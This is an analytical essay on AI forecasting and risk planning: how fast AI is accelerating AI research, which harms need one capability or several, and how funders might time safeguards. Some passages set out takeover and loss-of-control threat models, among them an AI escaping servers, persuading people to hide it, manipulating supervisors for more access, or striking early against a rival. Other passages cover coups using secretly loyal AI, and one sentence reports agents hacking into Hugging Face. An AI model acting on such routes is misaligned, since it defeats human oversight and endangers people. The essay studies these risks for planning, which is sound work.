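The speed-up surprised people who study it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's estimate with the release of Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, was at least 1.5 times. The newest figure depends partly on internal models that the public can't use. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

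Outside data now suggest the same. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 162.5. A rise of 11.5 points by 11 November is about 27 points a year, or 1.9 times Epoch's earlier trend. This matches METR's figure partly by luck, since the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone allows anything from 19 to 35 points a year. A week later, another of thezvi's posts, *AI #195*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched the record, so the fast progress isn't confined to Anthropic.

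It is harder to tell how far the acceleration can go. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If half the time that progress takes were human labour and the other half were waiting for experiments to run, a twelvefold gain in labour productivity would make progress 1 / (1/2 + 1/24), or about 1.85, times as fast. That is close to what METR measured. With the same split, even infinitely productive staff could only double the original pace.

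Other explanations don't involve a hard limit of two. The answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people may overrate how much a tool helps them. The estimate of 1.9 also covers a whole year, so it may not yet reflect the full effect of the most productive model, which is new. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks big enough to stop further acceleration, which counts against a hard limit. But outsiders can't properly examine that judgement because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the redactions by arguing that details of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

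In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa points out that METR's judgement concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, which matters most for the dispute over stages. AI was already improving quickly on those tasks, and a doubling there is compatible with any rate of progress in laboratory biology, including no acceleration. Planners therefore shouldn't apply the 1.9 in the lag table to biology without separate evidence.

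### A single jump or a feedback loop

Anthropic seems to expect more, since it said in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the threshold compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research, and that Anthropic can meet it by either observing or expecting a doubling. Cotra had no part in METR's investigation and hasn't read the unredacted report.

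She also writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It would compound if better AI sped up research, which then improved AI further, with each round taking less time than the last. It would fade if good ideas became harder to find, or experiments more expensive, faster than AI could compensate. The table gives three invented examples of how many months the index might take to rise by each successive 10 points.

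| Case | First rise | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in speed | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compounding | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fading | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The evidence up to November 2026 covers roughly the first two columns, where the three cases are identical. A lagging domain 10 points behind would cross four months late during the second rise in every case. By the fourth rise, it would cross one month late if the acceleration compounded and eight months late if it faded. If the compounding never stopped, the index would become infinite after 16 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow it down. The dispute is about how soon that would happen, and extrapolating from one change of pace can't settle it.

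### What to look for

Several observations could separate the two sides within a year or two.

| Observation | Supports defenders of stages if | Supports their critics if |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of models released within the same six months | they remain highly correlated across domains | most of the correlation disappears |
| A new test of an unusual ability | models rank as they do on the general index | the ranking is very different |
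| The next 10-point rise in the index | it takes less time than the last one | it takes as long or longer |
| Slow domains after research speeds up | they improve faster without special training | they improve only where companies pay for new data |

Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual ability and explains why this is difficult. Nobody outside the companies knows what data their models were trained on, so a test that seems unusual may resemble the training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make AI look more uneven than it is. A researcher could reduce that bias by choosing the abilities before testing any models and publishing every result.

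Only the companies have the information needed to measure the pace of AI research directly. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They want companies to monitor this in a standard format, so that companies could share the figures if coordination became necessary. Each company has a reason to withhold these figures, which might help competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest agreements across the industry. They think outsiders' estimates, based on indirect signs, would be far less reliable.

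The most informative experiment for slow domains would be a larger version of the 2025 biology trial, using the models of late 2026. The best score on Epoch's index rose by roughly 25 points over that period. If novices with the new models complete far more of the laboratory work than novices with only the internet, general progress has carried over to a physical skill that few customers pay for. If the two groups still do about equally well, more than a year of rapid benchmark progress has done little to close that gap.

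## Which dangers need one capability and which need several

Harms that depend on AI capabilities may come in a predictable order even if nobody can predict which capability will arrive next. Some harms need only one of several capabilities. A gang that wants to extort money from a company could use an AI system that is good at either hacking or deceiving staff, so the danger begins once AI is good enough at one of them. Other harms need several capabilities together. An AI system that had to break out of its developer's servers and then persuade people to hide it would need both skills, so that danger begins only once AI is good enough at both.

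A first-crossing harm is one that any capability in a set can cause, so it begins when the first of them crosses its threshold. A last-crossing harm needs every capability in the set, so it begins when the last one crosses. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the same distinction for conditions in general. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions can cause a disaster, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs all of them, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition.

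### How unevenness separates the risks

Suppose AI is equally likely to cross each of the four danger thresholds at any moment in a 30-month period, and no crossing affects another. On average, the four crossings divide the period into five equal parts, so they come at months 6, 12, 18 and 24.

| Length of the period | Average first crossing | Average last crossing | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
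| 15 months | month 3 | month 12 | 9 months |
| 30 months | month 6 | month 24 | 18 months |

With n thresholds and a period of L months, the first crossing comes on average at L / (n + 1) and the last at nL / (n + 1).

This result helps defenders of stage models. Anyone who builds stages from capabilities has to predict which of the 24 orders will occur, but the first crossing comes before the last in all of them. A planner could therefore define the stages by risks instead, with an early stage for harms that need any one capability and a later stage for harms that need all four. The more unevenly the capabilities arrive, the more time there is between the two stages.

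It is certain which of the two harms becomes possible first only if they have at least one capability in common. Suppose a biological attack needs only biology, and an AI takeover needs cyber offence and persuasion. The takeover becomes possible first if biology is the last of the three to arrive, which happens in eight of the 24 possible orders.

### Misuse: one capability, several skills

Misuse comes close to needing only one dangerous AI capability, because people supply the intent, the plan and many of the skills that the AI lacks. A thief may need help only with cyber offence, and a terrorist only with biology.

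But a single domain can contain several requirements. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did better at most single tasks, but not at finishing the central sequence. An attack becomes feasible only when AI provides the last skill the attacker lacks. Suppose one attack needs skills that arrive in months 4 and 20, and another needs skills that arrive in months 9 and 11. Misuse begins in month 11, when the second attack becomes feasible, although the first dangerous skill arrived in month 4.

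### Takeover: the list depends on the outcome

Human extinction has the longest list of requirements. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes how his team looked for ways AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

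- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

Only the third closely matches one of the four dangerous capabilities. Cyber offence might provide part of the second, but an aim isn't a capability. The AI would also have to keep running after most people had died, because a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Once its human helpers were dead, it would probably need robots to maintain its power supply. On this account, extinction would probably become possible only well after AI had mastered persuasion and hacking.

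An AI needs less capability to cause a lesser catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI doesn't have to be superhuman at everything if it has certain "crucial capabilities". He discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he counts any event that kills ten million people or more as catastrophic. Many combinations of capabilities could be equally dangerous, and the level an AI needs in each depends on how good the world's defences are. The published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, says that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

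Some apparent requirements may also be unnecessary. Sotala points out that an AI doesn't have to hack its way out of a company that releases it for profit. An AI that officially only gives advice may not have to leave at all if managers no longer dare to ignore it. An AI also wouldn't always wait until it was likely to win, and a failed attempt could still kill millions. If it expected a 5 percent chance of success now but only 2 percent next year, because a rival AI might act first, it would have a reason to try now.

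Carlsmith, who proposed the "sweet spot", takes the other approach and models existential risk from power-seeking AI as conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold, according to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*. The two approaches are compatible, since there may be many routes to takeover, each with several requirements. The danger then begins when AI meets all the requirements of any one route.

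A permanent takeover is therefore likely to become possible later than most misuse, but AI systems acting on their own can cause some harm with very few capabilities. OpenAI's agents needed hacking skills to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they didn't need to be able to automate research or win over the public. Stages based on risks should separate small failures of control from permanent ones, and shouldn't put all misuse before all misalignment.

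### Coups: what the plotter already has

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people deploy. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

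How many AI capabilities someone needs to stage a coup depends on what he already has. A president commands an army and knows how the state works, so his main problem is finding enough people who will carry out illegal orders. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would solve that problem, even if the systems were poor at inventing weapons. The head of an AI company has no army and would probably need several of the other capabilities. As AI improves, a coup could therefore become possible for one person years before it does for another.

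Loyalty isn't a capability threshold, and neither is exclusive access, which is a lead over everyone else and can end. Suppose a group has unmatched cyber tools from month 6 to month 12 and unmatched weapons from month 14 to month 20. If its coup needs both leads at once, the uneven arrival prevents it. If the cyber lead lasted ten months, the two would overlap from month 14 to month 16. Even without an overlap, the group might use its cyber lead to gain something more lasting, such as money or control of the police.

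### When people or other systems fill the gaps

A harm that needs all four capabilities can begin before AI crosses the last threshold if people or other tools supply the missing capabilities. The table uses the 30-month example.

| Missing capabilities that others can supply | Average start of a harm that needs all four |
|---|---|
| none | month 24 |
| any one | month 18 |
| any two | month 12 |
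| any three | month 6 |

Suppose a harm requires four capabilities. If others can supply any three, the harm begins as soon as an AI reaches the required level in one. Harms that need one capability and harms that need several then no longer come in separate stages.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives a simple economic model in which output is the product of productivity at each task, and a firm can give each task to whoever does it better, a person or an AI. The same arithmetic applies to a crime if each task's productivity is replaced by its chance of success. The numbers used here are invented.

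| Step | Person alone | AI alone | Each step done by the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness in a company's software | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Write a program that uses it | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Recruit an accomplice inside the company | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| All three | 4.8% | 8.1% | 64.8% |

An AI's weakest skill hardly protects a company from a criminal who doesn't use that skill. Coey calls an uneven AI's worst-case performance a lagging indicator of what it can do. He adds that dividing the work helps less when a job doesn't split neatly into tasks.

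Criminals and coup plotters willingly supply the capabilities their AI lacks, whereas a misaligned AI has to pay, deceive or persuade people to help it. A missing capability should therefore delay an AI takeover more than it delays misuse or a coup, unless people have already given the AI the staff and resources it needs.

AI systems can also supply capabilities that other AI systems lack, since a different system may be the first to cross each of the four thresholds. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can combine their capabilities to reach a forbidden goal even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, where reaching the third requires both of the others. A diagram that shows only links between pairs of capabilities can't represent this joint requirement. A company could therefore find each of its systems safe when tested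 alone and still have no guarantee about what they could do together. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Requirements that nobody has settled

A last-crossing harm becomes possible only when the last thing it needs is in place, so estimating when that will happen requires a list of what it needs. Researchers haven't agreed on such a list for loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 had enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage. Eight of the 12 describe great harm that people could eventually contain, such as an engineered pandemic or a failure of critical infrastructure. The other four end in human extinction.

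Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which capabilities are necessary, which smaller skills make up each capability, and at what level a capability becomes dangerous. For example, many researchers worry about AI that can spread and adapt on its own, but they disagree about whether it must be able to copy itself to be a threat.

In the 30-month example, a planner who thinks a harm needs all four capabilities, when any one is enough, will expect it 18 months too late on average. A planner who makes the opposite mistake will expect it 18 months too early on average, which may waste money but leaves time to prepare.

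One strong ability may also replace another. A very persuasive system could persuade an employee to share a password instead of stealing it. If takeover needs automated research and either cyber offence or persuasion, it becomes possible at month 17.5 on average, compared with month 22.5 if it needs all three.

Even if researchers agreed on the list, separate thresholds could miss the danger. Stix and colleagues say that individual thresholds don't usually cover the risks from compounding capabilities, such as a certain level of one ability combined with a certain level of another. Suppose a plan has two independent steps, and a company sets the threshold for each at an 80 percent success rate. A system that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time crosses neither threshold but completes the plan 49 percent of the time. A system with success rates of 80 percent on one step and 20 percent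 on the other crosses one threshold but completes the plan only 16 percent of the time.

A company could add a test of the whole plan, but only for plans that somebody has thought of. The playbook therefore recommends controlling the conditions in which people use AI, which doesn't require a full list of dangerous capabilities. It covers three things:

- **Deployment context** is where people use a system and for what. A system that transcribes old military documents is less dangerous than one that helps to select targets.
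- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities within the system's reach, such as email or the ability to open cloud computing accounts.
- **Permissions** are what people authorise the system to do with those resources. For example, it might be able to read posts on a social media site but not publish any.

Withholding resources works best against last-crossing harms, because withholding any one necessary resource blocks them. A first-crossing harm remains possible as long as any route is open. If four barriers each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, a harm that has to get past all four succeeds in 0.01 percent of cases, while a harm that has to get past any one of them succeeds in about 34 percent.

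Real barriers may fail together, because a system that can manipulate one supervisor into giving it more access may be able to manipulate the next. Stix and colleagues warn of such manipulation, and expect companies and governments to grant more access even without it, because restrictions make AI less useful. They think these restrictions can reduce the danger now and in the near future but may not be enough in the longer term.

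### Crossings that come together

The 18-month gap in the example also depends on the crossings being independent, but one new model can improve at several things at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single model crosses all four thresholds at once, at a random time in the 30 months, and that otherwise the crossings are independent. The first crossing then comes at month 10.5 on average and the last at month 19.5, so the average gap falls to nine months. Independent crossings spread over 15 months instead of 30 would have the same average gap.

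If automated research came first and made the other capabilities arrive sooner, harms that need all four capabilities might follow soon after harms that need only one. A stage model based on risks would still have the order right, but the two stages might be too close together to plan for separately.

### When one danger opens another

One danger can also make another worse. Suppose a company has a model that could help people make biological weapons, but safeguards block requests for that help. If AI becomes good enough at hacking to defeat the company's security, thieves could use it to steal the model and then remove the safeguards. The biological danger would increase even though no AI system had become better at biology.

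With safeguards in place, this danger requires a way past the protection as well as capability in biology. If the model crosses the biology threshold in month 4 and hackers become able to steal it in month 10, the danger begins in month 10, or in month 4 if the company publishes the weights as soon as the model is ready. Better computer security therefore also lowers the risk of biological attacks, and a planner who counts only the cyber attacks it prevents will spend too little on it.

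The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 participants, concludes that AI risk emerges from interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them. It defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If AI raised each of the three by 50 percent, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high, but an analyst who looked only at the threat would expect it to be 1.5 times as high. The formula is a way of organising the analysis, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

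Sotala suggests that an early AI disaster could also weaken institutions, so that another AI project that got out of control would do more damage.

A coup could also raise the risk of AI takeover. A commenter on Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control those systems.

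Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attempted coup is 5 percent, and that the risk of AI takeover is 8 percent without an attempt and 30 percent with one. The overall takeover risk is then 9.1 percent. Preventing the attempt would lower it to 8 percent and also remove the risk that the plotter succeeds. The survival formula treats the two dangers as independent, so it would leave out that 1.1 percentage point reduction.

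## Dividing effort over time when the order of arrival is unknown

A funder has to choose this year's projects before knowing which danger will come next. The choice depends partly on how bad each danger would be and when the work would do the most good. Some work is worth more if done later, because people will understand the danger better by then. Other work takes so long that it has to start before anyone can be sure it will be needed.

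### What to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another danger mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway.

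Other considerations favour starting early. If people are working on the wrong problem, they lose less by changing course sooner. Someone who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than someone who takes it at 50. Early work can also increase the labour available later, and Ord thinks an extra hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of future work. Finally, some research has many stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

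He concludes that people should begin with recruitment, training and choosing a direction, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He finds it plausible that early research on a specific danger is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. A recruitment drive that produces a hundredfold gain over 20 years may achieve nothing within one year, so the advice no longer suits cyber offence, where the danger is already here.

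Resources saved for later can also disappear. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) estimated that funding for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew about 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. One of the funders it named, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

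### Why an early arrival deserves extra work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early, and Ord added it to the end of his own essay. If a danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra person makes a bigger difference than if it comes late, when many more people will have had the chance.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work done before the deadline.

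He compares two problems. In S, people have to make human-level AI safe within 20 years, and in L they have to do it between 20 and 70 years from now. The value of extra work on S, relative to L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford guessed the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought that problem less than a quarter as likely.

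This model assumes that work done today doesn't attract any more work. Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the opposite assumption, that the total work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. A 1 percent boost today is then still a 1 percent boost at the deadline, whenever that comes. The work done in the past, h, replaces the other two ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

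On this model, work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

The guesses varied widely, with estimates of r(L)/r(S) ranging from 1.4 to 30. With the other ratios at their medians, that range moves the first result from about 0.5 to 9.9, so the model doesn't show which problem should come first. It does support Cotton-Barratt's more modest conclusion that neither is worth hundreds of times as much as the other, so an unusually good project on one can be more valuable than an ordinary project on the other.

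The same reasoning applies over a few years. Suppose researchers do 100 researcher-years of work on a danger this year, and the amount doubles annually. If the danger arrives after one year, they will have done 100 researcher-years, and if it arrives after three, 700. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth seven times as much in the early case. If the chance of an early arrival is 20 percent and of a late one 80 percent, work that helps only in the early case has a relative expected value of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work that helps only in the late case.

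Cotton-Barratt suspects that people neglect such work because it usually looks foolish afterwards. Preparing for an event with a 20 percent chance will turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five, even if it was the right decision.

### Leaving later questions to AI

AI labour could make r(L) far larger than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 post by Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and another colleague, builds on this possibility. It concerns AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about advanced AI. The field has more open questions than people to answer them. Once AI can do this research, answers will be so much easier to get that today's work on later questions could be worth orders of magnitude less. The post therefore recommends concentrating on decisions that people will have to make before AI can do the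 research.

It defines the early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

Questions to work on now include which checks and balances will stop working as AI takes over more of society's work, whether misaligned AI could be dangerous before superintelligence, and which early choices would be hard to reverse. Questions that can wait include how to align superintelligence, what laws should govern life alongside it, and how to prevent coups that only very strong AI makes possible. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues don't know whether severe biological risks from AI belong to the early period.

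They allow some exceptions. A brief first look at a later question is often worthwhile, in case postponing it was a mistake. Work on basic concepts is often worthwhile too, because AI might learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

The main difficulty is that AI may become good at strategy late. AI tends to improve slowly where answers are hard to check, and it may take decades to find out whether a treaty was a good idea. AI systems could therefore speed up their own development, or even be able to take over, before they can give good advice about either. The post acknowledges that an awful lot might happen in the early period if strategy research comes late. But the alignment of superintelligence would then be an early question, and postponing it would be a mistake. The principle would still hold, but people can't use it to sort the questions without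 a view on the order in which capabilities will arrive.

A simple calculation indicates how confident they would need to be. Let q be the probability that AI help arrives before people need the answer, and suppose that today's work keeps only 1 percent of its value if it does. The expected share of its value is

0.01q + (1 − q).

| Chance that AI help arrives in time | Expected value of today's work |
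|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 2.0% |

Suppose a question about superintelligence matters 20 times as much as an early question. If the chance of timely help is 90 percent, working on the superintelligence question now is still worth about twice as much as working on the early one (20 × 0.109 = 2.2). If the chance is 99 percent, it is worth less than half as much. The argument for postponing the most important questions therefore requires near certainty about the order of arrival, which nobody has.

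A commenter on the post warns against treating this calculation as a simple discount, or "haircut". If the work matters mainly in futures where AI help comes too late, researchers should design it for those futures, which the commenter expects to be significantly worse than the others. If, for example, a company had automated researchers but no AI whose strategic advice it could trust, a short guide for directors with a week to decide could be more useful than a theory that future AI systems were supposed to complete.

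### A portfolio across dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that plans should cover a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from three years to 100. He argues that ministers should neither pick whichever credible date suits them nor wait for experts to agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are very close, when only blunt responses will be left.

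He wants governments to give an early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have overdone this and neglected projects that need five years or more. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Founding an organisation or a field of research can be worth many times more than a quick project, which easily makes up for a similar loss.

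A commenter on the post disagrees and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. By those estimates, Ord's book would keep only half its value if it had to appear before AI research was fully automated. The commenter also argues that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true.

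How to divide effort over time depends on how closely the work is tied to today's institutions. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment and a much stronger public reaction.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord recommends that individuals specialise rather than prepare for every date, while governments and the safety community make sure that somebody is working on each plausible timeframe. A funder who faces several dangers would need to cover several dates for each, which makes it more important to know how long each safeguard takes to build.

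### One danger now, another on the way

In this invented example, a foundation can start one safeguard today and another in a year. Danger A is already present. Danger B will arrive within the next 48 months, with every date equally likely, and its safeguard takes 18 months to build.

Starting A's safeguard a year late adds 12 unprotected months, however long the safeguard takes to build, because the danger is present throughout.

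If work on B's safeguard starts today, the safeguard is ready in month 18. There is a 37.5 percent chance that B arrives before then, in which case there are nine months without a safeguard on average, so the expected gap is 3.4 months. If work starts a year late, the safeguard is ready in month 30. The chance that B arrives first is then 62.5 percent and the average gap is 15 months, so the expected gap is 9.4 months, six months longer than if work starts today.

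B's safeguard should therefore go first only if B does more than twice as much harm as A in each unprotected month. For a catastrophe, the harm per month is how bad it would be multiplied by the hazard rate, which is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't yet.

For a safeguard that takes L months to build, starts D months late and protects against a danger that arrives within W months, the extra gap is

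D × (L + D/2) / W,

as long as the late safeguard would still be ready within the W months. The table keeps the 12-month delay and the 48-month window. In its last row the safeguard would not be ready in time, so the figure comes from a direct calculation.

| Time to build B's safeguard | Extra unprotected months if it starts a year late | B goes first if its monthly harm is more than |
|---|---|---|
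| almost none | 1.5 | 8 times A's |
| 6 months | 3 | 4 times A's |
| 18 months | 6 | 2 times A's |
| 36 months | 10.5 | 1.1 times A's |
| 48 months | 12 | A's |

A long project is urgent even if the danger it addresses is years away. A vaccine factory that takes three years to build is almost as urgent as a safeguard against an equally harmful danger that is already present. Forethought mostly favours work on early changes but accepts that work on later ones sometimes needs to start early.

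The severity of a harm can matter as much as the time needed to build a safeguard against it. If B does three times as much harm per month as A, B's safeguard should be built first whenever it takes more than ten months. If B does ten times as much, its safeguard should always be built first. But if there is an even chance that B never arrives, the expected harm from delaying its safeguard halves, and B would have to do four times as much harm as A for an 18-month safeguard to go first.

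### Three ways to divide a budget

A planner who follows the current stage would always start with A, because B hasn't arrived. In the 18-month case, that is the right choice if B does less than twice A's harm. If B does five times A's harm, delaying its safeguard does as much harm as 30 unprotected months of A, while starting with A avoids only 12. Following the current stage works best when safeguards are quick to build or warnings come well in advance.

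Someone who weighs dangers by expected harm can also go wrong by comparing the total harm each would do without safeguards, instead of the harm that delaying each safeguard would add. With no safeguards, A would be live for all 48 months and B for an average of 24, so B would do more total harm if its monthly harm were more than twice A's. Ranking by total harm happens to give the right order when B's safeguard takes 18 months. If that safeguard takes almost no time and B does three times A's monthly harm, the ranking puts B first when A should go first. If it takes 36 months and B does 1.5 times A's monthly harm, the ranking puts A first when B should go first.

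A deeper objection is that the estimates are unreliable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful set of similar past events and no precise model from which to derive probabilities. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. If estimates of B's harm ranged from a tenth of A's to ten times A's, a planner could justify starting with either danger.

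Narayanan and Kapoor would rather choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. Their central strategy is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret" policies:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
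- building the capacity for good defences and policy, for example by hiring more technical experts in government
- preparing for identified dangers, for example with early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI

The fourth group includes open model releases and other measures that promote competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think these would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and preparing to change course. A government can stop funding competition, but nobody can recall the weights of a published model, so the value of the fourth group depends on the order of arrival in a way that the value of the others doesn't.

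Even broad measures that nobody regrets use money that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose a broad programme would prevent 30 percent of the harm from whichever of four dangers comes next, while a specific safeguard would prevent 80 percent of the harm from only one of them. If the four are equally likely to come next and equally harmful, the specific safeguard prevents an average of 20 percent of the harm, so the broad programme is better. With equal harms, the specific safeguard is better if its danger has more than a 37.5 percent chance of coming next. Cyber offence is already a danger, so a planner who funds only general resilience would be ignoring what is known.

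Resilience also depends on many organisations acting. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan want security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. They concede that governments have invested little in such work, and that the American government isn't known for coordinating its agencies. A planner should therefore discount the expected benefit of a broad programme by the chance that organisations won't carry it out properly.

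Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the value of restricting access to models because it can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. But a few months can help a great deal if people use them to build defences. In the 18-month example, a restriction that postponed B by six months would reduce the expected gap from 3.4 months to 1.5 if work on the safeguard started today. They accept a milder version of this argument, that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

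### When to move the money

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they know which rules they will need. Their proposals include requiring AI companies to report to the government, testing models before release, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They assume that this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until it knows which rules it needs may be too late.

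The lead-time example shows how valuable this can be. Suppose the first 12 months of work on B's safeguard go to design and permits, which account for a tenth of the total cost, and a reliable warning comes six months before B arrives.

| Plan for B's safeguard | Expected unprotected months |
|---|---|
| Start the whole project today | 3.4 |
| Do the design and permits today, and build after the warning | 3.4 |
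| Start the whole project in a year | 9.4 |
| Do nothing until the warning | 12.4 |

Early preparation gives the same protection as starting the whole project today, but leaves 90 percent of the money free until the warning comes. Without preparation, waiting for the warning is worse than starting in a year regardless of whether it has come. If the warning might never come, the foundation should set a date to build anyway. A government that gives an agency flexible powers in advance also needs courts or legislators to oversee the agency, because the wrong leader could use those powers to take lasting control.

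A signal is therefore most useful if it comes before the remaining work has to start. Many familiar signals come later. A major attack is clear evidence of danger, but by then it is too late to start a safeguard that takes 18 months. Companies often designate models around the time of release, which may also be too late. Planners need earlier signs, such as results from laboratory trials or from tests on unreleased models.

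| Signal | Change in effort |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI complete more steps of a laboratory task, even if few finish | start the biological safeguards that take longest to build |
| A model with published weights approaches the hacking skill of the best closed models | speed up repairs in hospitals, schools and small firms |
| AI research speeds up, but AI advice on strategy doesn't improve | bring forward the questions that people had postponed |
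| AI advice on strategy proves reliable on questions that people can check | move human researchers to decisions due sooner |
| Extra money for a live danger buys little more protection | give the next grant to a later danger or a broad measure |

It helps a foundation to write down a numerical threshold for a signal in advance, because that makes new evidence harder to explain away later. Suppose B does 1.5 times as much harm per month as A. With an 18-month safeguard and a 48-month window, delaying B adds harm equal to nine months of A, so A goes first. If new evidence shortens the window to less than 36 months, B should go first.

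The passage of time can also be evidence of how soon B will arrive. If a year passes without B, only 36 months of the original window remain, so B is more likely to arrive in any given month than before, which is a reason to hurry. Someone who thought the chance of B arriving in the next month was the same however long people had already waited would learn nothing from that year about how soon to expect it.

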